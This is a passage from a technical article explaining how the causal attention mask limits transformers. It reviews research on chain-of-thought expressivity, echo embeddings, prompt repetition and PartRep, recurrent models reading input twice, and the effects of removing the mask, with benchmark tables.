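A decoder can also overcome both barriers by writing intermediate results. In the look-up task, it can write the clerk's name as a new token, then look up the town from that token's position. Chen and colleagues showed that one layer is enough if the model writes one such token per look-up.

For Count3, Ewer and colleagues give a program in which the decoder writes about 2*n* extra tokens. Because the decoder has already read *n* and the last number, it can first list the partner each number would need. It then writes how many matches each number has.

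Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise how much this adds in general. Without extra tokens, the known results place transformers with realistic precision inside a class called TC⁰. It consists of the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with "and", "or", "not" and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. This class is too coarse to separate encoders from decoders, since both are in it. For decoders that write extra tokens, the results depend on how many they write:

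| Extra tokens for an input of length *n* | Problems the decoder can solve |
|---|---|
| **about log *n*** | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| **about *n*** | all that take linear time, and none that need more than quadratic time |
| **any fixed power of *n*** | exactly those that take polynomial time |
| **unlimited** | everything a computer can compute |

The results in the middle two rows assume a simplified kind of attention, which averages over the positions with the highest score. Most researchers believe TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all problems that take polynomial time, but this hasn't been proved. Chen and colleagues prove, without assuming that TC⁰ is smaller, that chain of thought allows a much smaller decoder of the same depth for their task.

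### From proofs to trained models

A proof that suitable weights exist is weak evidence that training will produce them. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven general theories with the performance of small trained transformers and large language models. Three of the seven theories assume a causal mask. Predictions that a task would be hard were right much more often than predictions that it would be easy.

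Several theories predict that transformers can't solve parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The small transformers did fail at it, but they couldn't even fit their training examples, which suggests that the failure came from training rather than from a limit on what the network can express. Two of the causal theories predict that finding the more common of two symbols is hard, yet small transformers learned to do it, including on strings longer than those in training. Altabaa and colleagues tested only single passes without chain of thought, and they left out results about particular tasks, such as Chen and colleagues' theorem.

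## Repeating the input to build better text embeddings

If a causal model receives a text twice, every word in the second copy comes after the whole of the first. In "The bank was muddy. The bank was muddy", the second "bank" can attend to the first "muddy" without any change to the mask or the model's weights. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) used this to make what they called echo embeddings, giving the model the text twice and pooling only the hidden states of the second copy. Without extra training, this raised the average score of the language model Mistral-7B by about 9 points on a selection of embedding tests. When they also trained the model for embedding, the gain from repetition was only 0.7 points.

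### What the second copy can read

Take a text of three tokens, A B C, and write its second copy as A′ B′ C′. The ordinary causal mask applies to all six positions:

| Position | Can attend to | Tokens its state can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | A | A |
| **B** | A, B | A, B |
| **C** | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| **A′** | A, B, C, A′ | A, B, C |
| **B′** | A, B, C, A′, B′ | A, B, C |
| **C′** | all six | A, B, C |

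The states in the first copy are the same as they would be without a second one, so an embedding has to use states from the second copy to benefit from the repetition.

In layer 1, the keys and values come directly from the token vectors, so A′ can collect information from A, B and C, as A could in a bidirectional encoder.

In layer 2, A′ reads the states that layer 1 produced. The state at C can reflect all three tokens, but the state at B reflects only A and B, whereas in an encoder it would also reflect C. A′ can still read C directly and combine it with B, but it can't read a state for B that takes C into account.

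In the repeated sentence about the bank, the second "The" can attend to "muddy" and to the first "bank", but the state at that "bank" is ambiguous between a lender and a riverside. The second "bank" can attend to "muddy", but the second "The" can't attend to that "bank" because it comes later. The second "was" can attend to both occurrences of "bank".

The shortfall is largest at the first position of the second copy. In a text of 100 tokens, that position can read states that reflect the whole text for only two tokens, itself and the last token of the first copy. For the other 98, it can read only states computed from part of the text. The last position of the second copy can read a state with full context for every token. One repetition gives every position in the second copy access to every token, but it does not reproduce a bidirectional encoder.

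A third copy, A″ B″ C″, fills the gap in layer 2, because A″ can attend to B′, which attended to C in layer 1. In longer texts a milder form of the problem returns in layer 3, because the states in the second copy came partly from incomplete states in the first. If the weights made each copy attend only to the one before it, every extra copy could match an encoder for one more layer. Matching a 12-layer encoder would then take 13 copies.

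The three-number example shows the effect of each copy. The text is again 1, 2, 4, every position attends equally to everything it can read, and the last number then changes to 10. These are the values at the first token after two layers:

| Where the first token is | Ending 4 | Ending 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal model, first copy** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Causal model, second copy** | 1.71 | 2.58 | 0.88 |
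| **Causal model, third copy** | 1.90 | 3.10 | 1.20 |
| **Encoder, one copy** | 2.33 | 4.33 | 2 |

Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, describe the same progression by dividing the attention table into blocks, one for each pair of copies. With *k* copies, a block is full if it shows one copy reading an earlier one, triangular if it shows a copy reading itself, and empty otherwise. The full blocks make up

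$$\frac{k-1}{k+1}$$

of all the blocks that aren't empty, which is a third for two copies and a half for three. Kukić and colleagues call the full blocks bidirectional. That describes which positions can be read, but not what their states contain, so the formula makes two copies look closer to an encoder than they are.

### The sentence about summer

Springer and colleagues introduce the problem with three sentences. A good embedding should place the query "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" closer to "Summer is her favorite but not the temp." than to "She loves summer for the warm evenings".

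The query and the last of these sentences share their first three words. A causal model computes identical states for those words in both sentences, so averaging the states into an embedding makes the sentences look more alike than they are. The paraphrase starts with different words, so its similarity to the query isn't inflated in this way.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, tested how much information early states contain about later words. They trained probes on five-word sentences to predict, for example, whether the object was a living thing. With two Llama models, the probes performed poorly on states at words before the object, but with BERT they performed well at every word.

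An echo prompt for the query would be "Rewrite the sentence: She loves summer but dislikes the heat, rewritten sentence: She loves summer but dislikes the heat". The researcher supplies both copies, so the model doesn't generate any text. The instruction is meant to encourage the model to use the first copy while processing the second. Its wording made little difference in Springer and colleagues' tests, where "repeat" worked as well as "rewrite".

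### Sentences with a shared beginning or ending

To check that the second copy encodes later text, Springer and colleagues had GPT-4 write sets of three sentences with the same opening: a query, a sentence that continued with the same meaning in other words, and one that continued with a different meaning. For instance, a cat that often sits by the window dreams of chasing birds in one sentence and is too lazy to dream of chasing anything in another.

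They then averaged Mistral-7B's states over only the shared opening. With a single copy of the input, those states are identical in all three sentences. In the second copy, the query's opening was usually more similar to the paraphrase's than to that of the sentence with a different meaning. This difference can only come from the text after the opening, so the model was using the access to later text that repetition provides.

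The next experiment compared whole sentences, measuring how often a paraphrase was closer to the query than a misleading sentence was. The misleading sentence shared its beginning with the query in one dataset and its ending in the other. Mean pooling over a single copy did badly on shared beginnings and well on shared endings, while echo embeddings did well on both. This is good evidence that the causal mask caused the errors, because a model that was poor at comparing sentences, or gave too much weight to shared words, should have had trouble with both datasets.

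Last-token pooling avoids the averaging problem, and it scored well on sentences with shared beginnings, though below echo. But when the researchers added one random token to the end of each sentence, last-token pooling failed, while echo with mean pooling was hardly affected. In a revised version of the paper, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2025) also tested last-token pooling on sentences with shared endings, where it did not capture the difference at the start. On the two datasets combined, neither mean pooling nor last-token pooling of a single copy did better than guessing.

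The same error appears in sentences that people wrote. Springer and colleagues took collections of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings and selected the 10% of pairs with the most similar first halves and the 10% with the most similar second halves. Single-copy embeddings generally overrated similarity more in the first group than in the second. Echo embeddings had about the same error in both groups. One collection, STS22, did not show this pattern with either method, and single-copy embeddings scored higher on it than echo embeddings, 61.23 to 57.60.

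### Benchmark scores without training

Springer and colleagues' first benchmark results come from a subset of MTEB, the standard collection of embedding tests. They call these results zero-shot because the models had not been trained to produce embeddings. For each method, they tried differently worded prompts and kept the one that did best on a dataset of financial questions.

| Input | Read-out | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
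|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text twice (echo)** | mean of second copy | 55.07 | 50.26 | 55.60 |
| **Text once** | mean | 45.88 | 44.65 | 45.15 |
| **Text twice (echo)** | last token | 36.60 | | |
| **Text once** | last token | 32.52 | | |
| **Text once, with a request for a one-word summary** | last token | 54.96 | 54.02 | 54.52 |

Mistral's largest gain with mean pooling was on rating sentence similarity, where echo raised the score from 56.97 to 72.40. In search, the score rose only from 20.35 to 23.61. Llama-2-7B did worse with echo on two types of task, falling from 18.63 to 16.12 in search and from 68.46 to 66.29 in judging whether two texts match. These are the two exceptions in the table by Springer and colleagues, who describe the improvement as consistent across every type of task and every model.

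Last-token pooling scored far lower with either input. As *ReverseEOL* (2026) notes, the last state of a model without embedding training mostly serves to predict the next token. Repeating the input doesn't help with this, but asking for a one-word summary does, because the next token is then a summary of the text, and the state that predicts it has to reflect the text's meaning.

The summary method needs only one copy of the input, and it matched echo on Mistral and beat it by almost 4 points on Llama-2-7B. These results weaken the case that early states are the main obstacle, because the one-word summary leaves those states unchanged. However, the summary method was more sensitive to prompt wording, and it did less well in the revised paper. There, averaged over all 56 English MTEB datasets, Mistral-7B scored 48.64 with echo, 43.69 with the one-word summary and 42.38 with a single copy.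 Llama-2-7B scored 45.84 with echo and 42.84 with the summary. The two versions of the paper used different datasets and chose their prompts differently, so it's still unclear which method is better. In both versions, echo with mean pooling clearly beat a single copy with mean pooling.

### What remains after fine-tuning

Anyone who wants good embeddings will normally train the model for the purpose. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 1.5 million examples, using the same data and settings for each method, and tested it on all 56 datasets:

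| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| **Text twice (echo)** | 64.68 | 64.22 |
| **Text once** | 63.98 | 62.96 |
| **Text once, causal mask removed** | 64.23 | |

With last-token pooling, echo raises the average score by 0.70 points. The gain is small but fairly widespread, since echo scored higher on 42 of the 56 datasets. The exceptions include two search tasks where echo scored much lower. On one, which involves finding arguments about controversial questions, echo scored 18.52 and the single copy 24.46. Springer and colleagues give no error ranges for these averages, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.70 would appear again in a second training run.

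Better training data made a larger difference than repeating the input. E5-Mistral, which starts from the same language model as Echo but reads each text once, scored 66.63 after training that included synthetic examples. Echo scored about the same as UAE-Large, an encoder-based embedding model that scored 64.64.

It is puzzling that any gain remains after fine-tuning, because the last token could already attend to the whole text, and fine-tuning could teach the model to collect what it needs there. Springer and colleagues offer two hypotheses and leave both to future work.

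One explanation is that the last token still depends on the states at earlier positions, which the model computed without the later text. This fits Ok and Lee's finding that models answer less accurately when the options come before the passage. It also fits the larger gain of 1.26 points with mean pooling, because a mean uses the early states directly. Removing the mask should help for the same reason, but it added only 0.25 points. The model had learned its weights with the mask, so it may have needed more training to adapt. The revised paper suggests that echo does better because it keeps the architecture used in pre-training.

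The other hypothesis is that last-token embeddings, which are poor before fine-tuning, keep some of that disadvantage afterwards. But echo's last-token embeddings are also poor before fine-tuning, averaging 31.55 in the zero-shot tests on all 56 datasets, slightly below the 31.94 for a single copy. A bad starting point could explain why last-token pooling falls short in general, but it doesn't obviously explain why echo gains from fine-tuning with the same pooling. The hypothesis about early states therefore looks more plausible, though a direct test would have to change those states without changing the amount of computation.

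### Twice the computation

Echo roughly doubles the computation needed for an embedding, because the model has to process twice as many tokens. The number of query-key comparisons grows about fourfold, but for short texts these are a small part of the total. The extra computation might also explain some of the gain, since the model can use a second full set of positions.

In 2024, Springer and colleagues argued that echo could save computation in training, but their results are better evidence that it can reach a higher score. After 280 of 720 training steps, echo scored 64.50, while the single copy scored 63.87 and improved only to 63.98 by the end. An echo step takes twice as much computation, so those 280 steps were equivalent to about 560 ordinary ones, fewer than the full 720. But single-copy training could also have stopped at step 280, with little loss in score and half of echo's computation.

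For a stricter comparison in the revised paper, Springer and colleagues halved the length of text that echo could use, so that two copies fit into the usual limit of 512 tokens. For fine-tuning, they also halved the number of training steps.

| Average over 56 datasets | Text once | Echo | Echo, matched computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral-7B, zero-shot** | 42.38 | 48.64 | 49.02 |
| **Mistral-7B, fine-tuned** | 63.98 | 64.68 | 64.66 |
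| **Sheared-Llama-1.3B, fine-tuned** | 61.26 | 62.01 | 61.65 |

Matching the computation barely reduced the gain in Mistral but removed about half of it in the smaller Sheared-Llama. The match is only approximate, because halving the length limit affects only long texts. Echo's zero-shot score on sentence similarity fell only from 73.74 to 73.64, which suggests that the model still received most of those short sentences in full, twice. If so, echo still needed double the computation for them.

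At even shorter limits, repetition can stop being worthwhile. Without training, echo beat a single copy under the causal mask at every limit tested, from 64 to 512 tokens, but it beat Mistral with its mask removed only above about 64 tokens. After fine-tuning, echo needed more than 128 tokens to do better. When the limit is very small, using half of it for a second copy cuts text that the embedding needs.

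A search engine that repeats its input has to do the extra computation for each of the millions of documents it embeds. With Mistral, a developer could avoid most of this computation by embedding half as much of each long document, if the rest adds little. This would work poorly for a legal contract with an important clause on its last page.

### Repetition in newer models

Kukić and colleagues tested repetition on seven models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including three from the Qwen3 family. The models had to label individual words, for example as part of the name of a person or a place. In "Washington was born in Virginia" and "Washington is humid in summer", the label for the first word depends on the words after it. If the sentence appears only once, a causal mask gives "Washington" the same representation in both cases, so the model can't label both correctly. Repetition should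 therefore help more here than with a summary read from the last token.

They fine-tuned each model with zero, one, two, four and eight extra copies of the input on four datasets, and repeated every run five times. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its own labels that are correct. One extra copy gave the largest improvement, and scores usually rose a little more up to two or four copies. The smallest models, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma2-2B, mostly got worse beyond that point.

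Each of the seven models averaged higher with its best number of copies than with its causal mask removed, either in every layer or only in the middle ones. The lead over the better of these alternatives ranged from 0.09 points in Gemma2-9B to 3.09 in Qwen3-1.7B. Reporting the best number of copies for each model favours repetition somewhat, and the smallest leads are well within the variation between runs, but the lead in Qwen3-1.7B is too large to explain this way. All seven models also beat RoBERTa, which averaged 78.53, but RoBERTa is much smaller. When the researchers cut a Qwen3 model down to RoBERTa's size, the two performed about equally well.

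Kukić and colleagues contrast the benefit they found from extra copies with the result of Springer and colleagues, who had reported no gain beyond the second copy. The two results don't directly conflict, because Springer and colleagues tested extra copies on embeddings of whole texts and without training, while Kukić and colleagues fine-tuned their models to use them. A label for a single word also depends on the state at that word, which may be near the start of the text, where the most room for improvement remains after a second copy. Kukić and colleagues themselves suspect that extra copies mainly give the model more room to process each token.

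They also found a way to avoid much of the slowdown. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the states from around layer 24 gave labels about as good as those from the last layer. A model that stopped there and processed three copies of the input was almost exactly as fast as the full model processing one, despite having three times as many tokens, probably because the sentences were too short to keep the processor fully occupied. With nine copies, the shortened model took more than twice as long as the full model with one.

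Echo has become a standard baseline. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) uses it and the one-word summary as two established baselines for embeddings from prompts, and *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) names the doubled length as Echo's drawback. Several newer methods aim for the same benefit in other ways. *ReverseEOL* reverses the text, so the ending comes before the beginning. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) lets the model continue the text and averages the states of the continuation, which gave better embeddings than the states of the original text. The continuation's tokens can attend to the whole text because they come after it, as the tokens of a second copy do.

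## Repeating the prompt to get better answers

Repetition also helps when a model has to write an answer instead of producing an embedding. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Google researchers Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven language models each prompt twice in a row and asked them to answer without reasoning. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and did not fall significantly in any. When the models reasoned before answering, the gain nearly disappeared.

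### Seven models and seven benchmarks

The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-V3. Five of the benchmarks were standard sets of science, general knowledge and mathematics questions, and the researchers wrote the other two. Three of the standard sets are multiple choice, and the researchers ran those once with the question first and once with the options first, which makes ten tests per model.

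They used McNemar's test with a threshold of 0.1 to decide what counted as a win or a loss. The test uses only the questions that a model got right with one version of the prompt and wrong with the other, and checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would likely produce. If repetition had no effect, about seven of the 70 tests would still cross the threshold, roughly half of them as losses. The actual result, 47 wins and no losses, is far from that. In the other 23 tests, the difference was too small to count either way.

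Repeating the prompt helped more when the options came before the question. In that order, only the second copy of the options can attend to the question. When the question comes first, the first copy of the options can already attend to it, so repetition adds less.

### Finding the 25th name

The most striking result comes from NameIndex, one of the two custom tasks, in which the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.33% right with one copy of the prompt and 97.33% with two. The other task, MiddleMatch, lists 40 names drawn from only ten different ones and asks which name appears directly between two others. All seven models improved strongly on both tasks. Leviathan and colleagues designed these tasks to demonstrate the method, so gains this large shouldn't be expected in ordinary use.

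Suppose a prompt lists names and then asks for the 25th. If the prompt appears once, the model computes its state at each name without access to the question, so it has to pick out the 25th name from the few positions at the end. If the prompt is repeated, every name in the second copy comes after the first copy of the question, so the state at the 25th name can record that this is the answer.

The task is possible with one copy despite the mask, because a name's place in the list depends only on the text before it. A model could count as it goes and store the number 25 at the 25th name. Flash-Lite's low score suggests that it didn't do this reliably.

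Three copies did about as well as two on most benchmarks, but often much better on these two tasks. Leviathan and colleagues also tested whether the gains came just from a longer input. They padded the prompt with full stops to the length of two copies and told the models to ignore them, and accuracy did not improve.

### Re-reading and repeated questions

The idea was about two years old by then. In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) had followed each question with "Read the question again:" and a second copy of it. Their main tests used two OpenAI models, davinci-003 and an early version of ChatGPT. When davinci-003 answered directly, re-reading added an average of 3.8 points in arithmetic, 2.5 in common-sense questions and 1.9 in symbolic puzzles. When it used chain of thought, the gains were 2.2, 1.2 and 5.3 points, respectively.

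ChatGPT was less consistent. It improved in 71% of the experiments, but repeating the question lowered its score on a set of algebra problems from 63.8% to 59.5% when the prompt didn't ask it to reason. On school mathematics with chain of thought, a plain second copy of the question raised its score from 78.8% to 79.4%, and including the added phrase raised it to 80.6%, so the phrase contributed more than the copy.

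Accuracy peaked when the model read the question two or three times, then declined. Xu and colleagues suspect that many copies lead the model to imitate the pattern and repeat the question instead of answering it. They also plotted attention in Llama 2 and found that words in the second copy attended to first-copy words that come later in the question. The model therefore uses the access to later words that repetition provides, although an attention map can't show that this improved the answers.

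A year later, in *Asking Again and Again*, Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2024) found no statistically significant effect from repeating only the question, not the passage it was about. They tried one, three and five copies of the question with five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, on three sets of questions. When the passage came first, accuracy averaged 73.7% with one copy and 73.5% with five.

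The causal mask can explain this. The question came after the passage, so its first copy could already attend to the whole passage. The passage couldn't attend to the question that followed it, and the researchers didn't repeat the passage.

Two of their other tests fit this explanation less well. In one, the prompt had no passage and was nearly all question, yet repeating the question raised average accuracy only from 39.6% to 40.5%. Those questions test memorised facts, and answering them may not depend much on comparing one part of a prompt with another. In the other test, the question appeared both before and after the passage, so the passage's tokens could attend to it. Accuracy was 73.1%, slightly lower than with the question only at the end. *Lost in the Middle* found the same for questions about a set of documents. But each dataset had only 500 questions, so a real gain of two points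 in a single model would have been hard to detect.

### Why reasoning removes most of the gain

Leviathan and colleagues reran some of their tests with a request to think step by step. Repeating the prompt then gave significantly better results in 5 of 28 tests, significantly worse results in 1 and no significant difference in 22. Chance alone would produce about three significant differences, so repetition may still have a small benefit.

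Reasoning text, like a second copy of the prompt, can attend to the whole prompt. When it begins by restating the problem, as it often does, the model writes part of the second copy itself. Leviathan and colleagues note that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning often learn to repeat parts of the request. A model that answers NameIndex by writing out the numbered list no longer needs a repeated prompt.

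*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much seven reasoning models copy from the prompt when they solve mathematics problems buried in long texts. With 8,000-token prompts, between 20% (a Claude model) and 44% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the three-token sequences in the reasoning also occurred in the prompt. Some of that overlap must be common phrases. But with 64,000-token prompts, more than half of the ten-token sequences in Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning also occurred in the prompt, and sequences that long are very unlikely to match by chance.

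Restating the prompt during reasoning is slow because the model writes one token at a time, whereas it processes a repeated prompt all at once during prefill. Leviathan and colleagues therefore suggest training reasoning models on repeated prompts, which might teach them to skip the restatement.

### Results on newer models

Leviathan and colleagues ran their tests in February and March 2025, on models now several generations old. In June 2026, Sapenov and Savelka's *mmPISA-bench* included a doubled prompt in a test of 25 school questions in 43 languages, each asked five times. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1's score rose from 78.9% to 84.2% when the prompt was doubled, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 87.5% to 86.6%.

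The length of the answers probably explains the difference. GPT-5.1 wrote about 11 tokens per question, just enough to state its choice. Claude wrote about 525, so it was in effect reasoning, even though the researchers had chosen it to represent a model without reasoning. For comparison with repetition, GPT-5.1 scored 93.7% with a single copy of the prompt at its lowest reasoning setting, writing about 108 tokens per answer. Because there are only 25 different questions, the 5-point gain from repetition could come from little more than one of them.

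When the prompt includes an image, repeating it helps even if the model reasons before answering. *Replay Before You Reply* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested repeating both the image and the question on 12 benchmarks, with prompts that allowed the models to reason. All 12 models improved on average. GPT-5.4 mini gained 1.7 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.3 and Gemini 3 Flash gained 1.1. Gemini 3 Flash improved most on a set of mathematical diagrams, from 76.8% to 82.4%. Three more recent open models gained between 1.6 and 4.0 points.

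When Zhang and colleagues repeated only text, the gain did shrink once the models reasoned. They attribute the difference to a model's ability to write out a question again but not an image. The image usually comes first, so the model computes the image's hidden states without the question, and written reasoning can't produce new ones that take the question into account.

### Recurrent models and the order of the input

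Recurrent models can benefit from a second reading for another reason. Their running summary has a fixed size, so they have to select what to keep as they process the input. Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Just read twice* that what a model needs to keep depends on the order of the input. If the question "When did Galileo move to Florence?" comes before a long article about him, the model only has to store one date, but if the question comes after the article, the model has to store every fact that someone might ask about.

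A problem about two sets of numbers shows how the order of the input affects how much a model must remember. Suppose a model reads 7, 11, 17, 16, 4, 6, 9, then a separator, then 8, 1, 5, 6, and must name the number that both sets contain. While it reads the first set, it can't tell which number will matter, so it has to store all seven. If two different first sets left it in the same state, some second set would require a different answer for each, but the model would give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong. With the shorter set first, it needs to store only four numbers. The memory it needs grows with the size of whichever set comes first.

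If the input appears twice, the order matters much less. The model can let the long set go by the first time, store the short set, and check the long set against it when it comes round again. Arora and colleagues prove that one kind of recurrent model can do this with memory proportional to the smaller set. They also prove a lower limit. For sets $A$ and $B$ and an input that appears *p* times, any recurrent model needs a state of at least

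$$c \cdot \frac{\min(|A|,|B|)}{p}$$

bits, where *c* is a constant. Not every efficient design benefits, however. For models built from gated convolutions, which mix neighbouring tokens with learned filters, the memory required still grows with the larger set even if the input appears twice.

Arora and colleagues repeated the text and the question in six tasks that require finding information in a given text. They report an average gain of 11.0 points across 16 recurrent models, but that figure seems to include two ordinary transformers, since only 14 of the 16 models in their results are recurrent. Those 14 gained 11.3 points on average. Based, a recurrent model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 51.8 with the input repeated, while a transformer trained on the same data scored 47.8 reading the input once.

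The two transformers gained 8.6 and 10.0 points. Transformers can look back at every token, so a shortage of memory can't explain their gains, and whatever does may also explain most of the improvement in the recurrent models. Ok and Lee's results also suggest that memory isn't always the main limit. Their recurrent model, FalconMamba, did much better with the passage before the question, even though that order demands more storage.

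### What repetition costs

Repeating a prompt doubles the space it takes up in the key-value cache. As with echo embeddings, the number of query-key comparisons grows about fourfold, but total computation only about doubles when the prompt is short. In the *PARTREP* tests (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the average prompt grew from 236 to 471 tokens and the computation from 1.55 to 3.14 trillion operations.

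Leviathan and colleagues measured no increase in response time from repeating the prompt, except for the two Claude models on very long prompts. But the model has to read a longer cache for every token it writes, customers who pay per input token pay twice as much for the prompt, and a prompt that fills more than half of the maximum length can't be repeated.

One way to save memory would be to process both copies and then delete the first from the cache. Leviathan and colleagues proposed this as future work, and Widjaja and colleagues tried it with Qwen2.5-3B. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell to 64.4%, below the 66.9% for a single copy. The states in the second copy evidently can't simply replace those in the first. (The deletion may also do damage of its own, because it removes the first tokens of the input, which often receive a large share of attention whatever they contain.)

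### Repeating only the surprising tokens

PartRep, the method of Widjaja and colleagues, appends only the tokens that the model found hardest to predict. The score for a token is

$$\text{surprise}(x_i) = -\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

A token the model gave a 90% probability scores 0.1, and one it gave a 1% probability scores 4.6. In "Anna put her keys down beside the stove", "stove" would probably score high and "the" low. Repeating a predictable word should add little, because the surrounding text already implies it.

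Measuring exactly how surprising each token is requires a full pass through the model. PartRep avoids this by using a small network trained to recognise the most surprising 15% of tokens from the hidden states after layer 18. It stops the pass there, picks the tokens, adds them to the end of the prompt after the words "Pay attention to these key tokens:", and continues. This takes 19% more cache and 60% more computation than a single copy of the prompt. Each new model needs its own small network.

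| Qwen2.5-3B | Prompt once | Prompt twice | PartRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC** (school science) | 79.8 | 82.8 | 81.4 |
| **OpenBookQA** (elementary science) | 76.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| **MMLU** (57 academic subjects) | 62.5 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| **MedQA** (medical exams) | 47.5 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| **SciQ** (science) | 90.3 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| **MMLU-Pro** (harder version of MMLU) | 27.8 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| **GSM8K** (school mathematics) | 84.2 | 87.3 | 85.5 |
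| **Average** | 66.9 | 68.5 | 68.3 |

PartRep keeps most of the benefit of full repetition, though that benefit is only 1.6 points here. On texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, where the savings matter more, PartRep did slightly better than full repetition when it repeated a larger share of the tokens. At 16,000 tokens, PartRep scored 73.2%, while full repetition and a single copy both scored 72.3%.

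The table also shows a clear case of harm, in which full repetition lowered the MMLU score by 2.2 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so this drop is unlikely to be chance. Leviathan and colleagues found no clear harm in any of their 70 tests. The MMLU score fell from 74.0% to 72.9% in Gemma 4 E4B but rose from 54.1% to 54.8% in Llama-3.2-3B. Widjaja and colleagues suggest that models cope less well with longer prompts, but doubled prompts of a few hundred tokens are still short by current standards. The cause is unclear, so anyone who wants to use repetition with a small model should test it on the intended task.

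### Is the causal mask the reason?

Repetition changes several things at once, so a gain doesn't prove that the causal mask was limiting the model. If models pay more attention to text near the end of the input, repeating only part of the prompt may well help partly by putting those words closer to the answer. PartRep repeats its chosen words right before the answer, which also indicates to the model that they matter. Nearness can't explain gains from repeating the full prompt, because the second copy of each word is exactly as far from the answer as the only copy was before, and the extra words are all further away.

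Some of the larger gain for prompts that put the options before the question could come from familiarity, which is harder to exclude. When such a prompt is repeated, the question in the first copy is followed by the options in the second, which is the more usual order. Familiarity would not explain the gains on prompts that already had the question first.

The most serious alternative explanation, as with echo embeddings, is that a second copy gives the model more computation. Xu and colleagues credited both the extra computation and the access to later text. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), which studied whether meaningless filler can help a transformer compute, lists repeating the question back to the user as a possible kind of filler. Filler tokens can add computing power in principle, but the paper cites tests in which they did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5.

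Two control experiments suggest that the content of the extra tokens matters. Padding with full stops did not help, and Widjaja and colleagues found that appending randomly chosen or highly predictable tokens from the prompt helped much less than appending surprising ones.

Zhang and colleagues' results with images make the padding test less convincing. They added an extra block after the image and the question, then made the model answer with direct access only to that block. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, even an image of random noise, which contains no information about the task, raised accuracy by 21 to 33 points over a baseline with no block. When the researchers stopped the block from attending to the question and the original image, most of the gain from such blocks disappeared. The models had evidently used the empty positions to store and process information from the prompt.

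A plain white or yellow image barely helped the same Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the image turns into a series of identical tokens, which are hard to compute with. The padding in the Google experiment was a row of full stops, which is also a series of identical tokens. It may therefore have failed because it was unsuitable as working space, rather than because extra working space is useless.

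Another comparison separates the two explanations more directly. They repeated only the image, placing the extra copy either before the question, where it couldn't attend to the question, or after, where it could. Averaged over three model families, the gain was 0.4 points with the copy before the question and 0.5 with it after. Repeating both the image and the question gained 0.8 points. Access to the question seems to have added very little, but placing an image after the question also moves the question farther from the answer, which could hide part of the benefit.

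The effect of reasoning doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either. Written reasoning also adds computation, so both predict that reasoning would make a second copy of the prompt redundant.

Repetition can also affect a model in ways unrelated to the causal mask. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a single word up to 30 times, added the start of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", and measured the probability that the model gave to the repeated word. In Qwen2.5-14B, that probability was 22% after three copies and 6.5% after thirty. For the average word, it fell from its peak in all 13 models, including two encoders without a causal mask.

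This has little direct bearing on doubled prompts. A list of one word is very different from a prompt, and the average probability peaked at three or more copies in 11 of the 13 models, so two copies would not normally be past the peak. It does show that more copies are not always better, as Xu and colleagues had found with questions.

A cleaner test of the mask would keep the second copy of the prompt but stop each word in it from attending to words that come after that word in the first copy. The model would then have the same number of extra positions with the same content, and would lack only access to later text. Any remaining gain could not come from getting around the mask.

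## Removing the mask or supplying a summary at the start

Repeating a text lets tokens in the second copy attend to words that come later in the text, but it doubles the number of tokens the model has to process. Other methods avoid this by removing the causal mask and retraining the model to work without it, or by putting a short summary of the whole text at the start, where later positions can attend to it. In models fine-tuned for embedding, either approach usually adds only one or two points on MTEB.

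### Why switching the mask off does damage

Removing the mask requires only a small code change, but the model was trained with the mask in place. In the earlier example, "bank" gave an attention weight of 0.27 to "The" and 0.73 to itself. Without the mask, these weights drop to 0.09 and 0.24, and the other two thirds goes to the words after "bank". Training never adjusted how an early word scores later ones, because their weight was always zero. The next layer then receives states unlike those it was trained on, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

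Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning questions with the causal mask, then tested it with the mask removed from the prompt. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 0.0%. Guessing would get about half of them right, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers.

Removing the mask also worsens embeddings. In *Token Prepending*, Fu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) removed it over the input sentence in Llama-2-7B without retraining, and the model's average score on seven sentence-similarity datasets fell from 76.86 to 43.70.

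### Retraining the model with LLM2Vec

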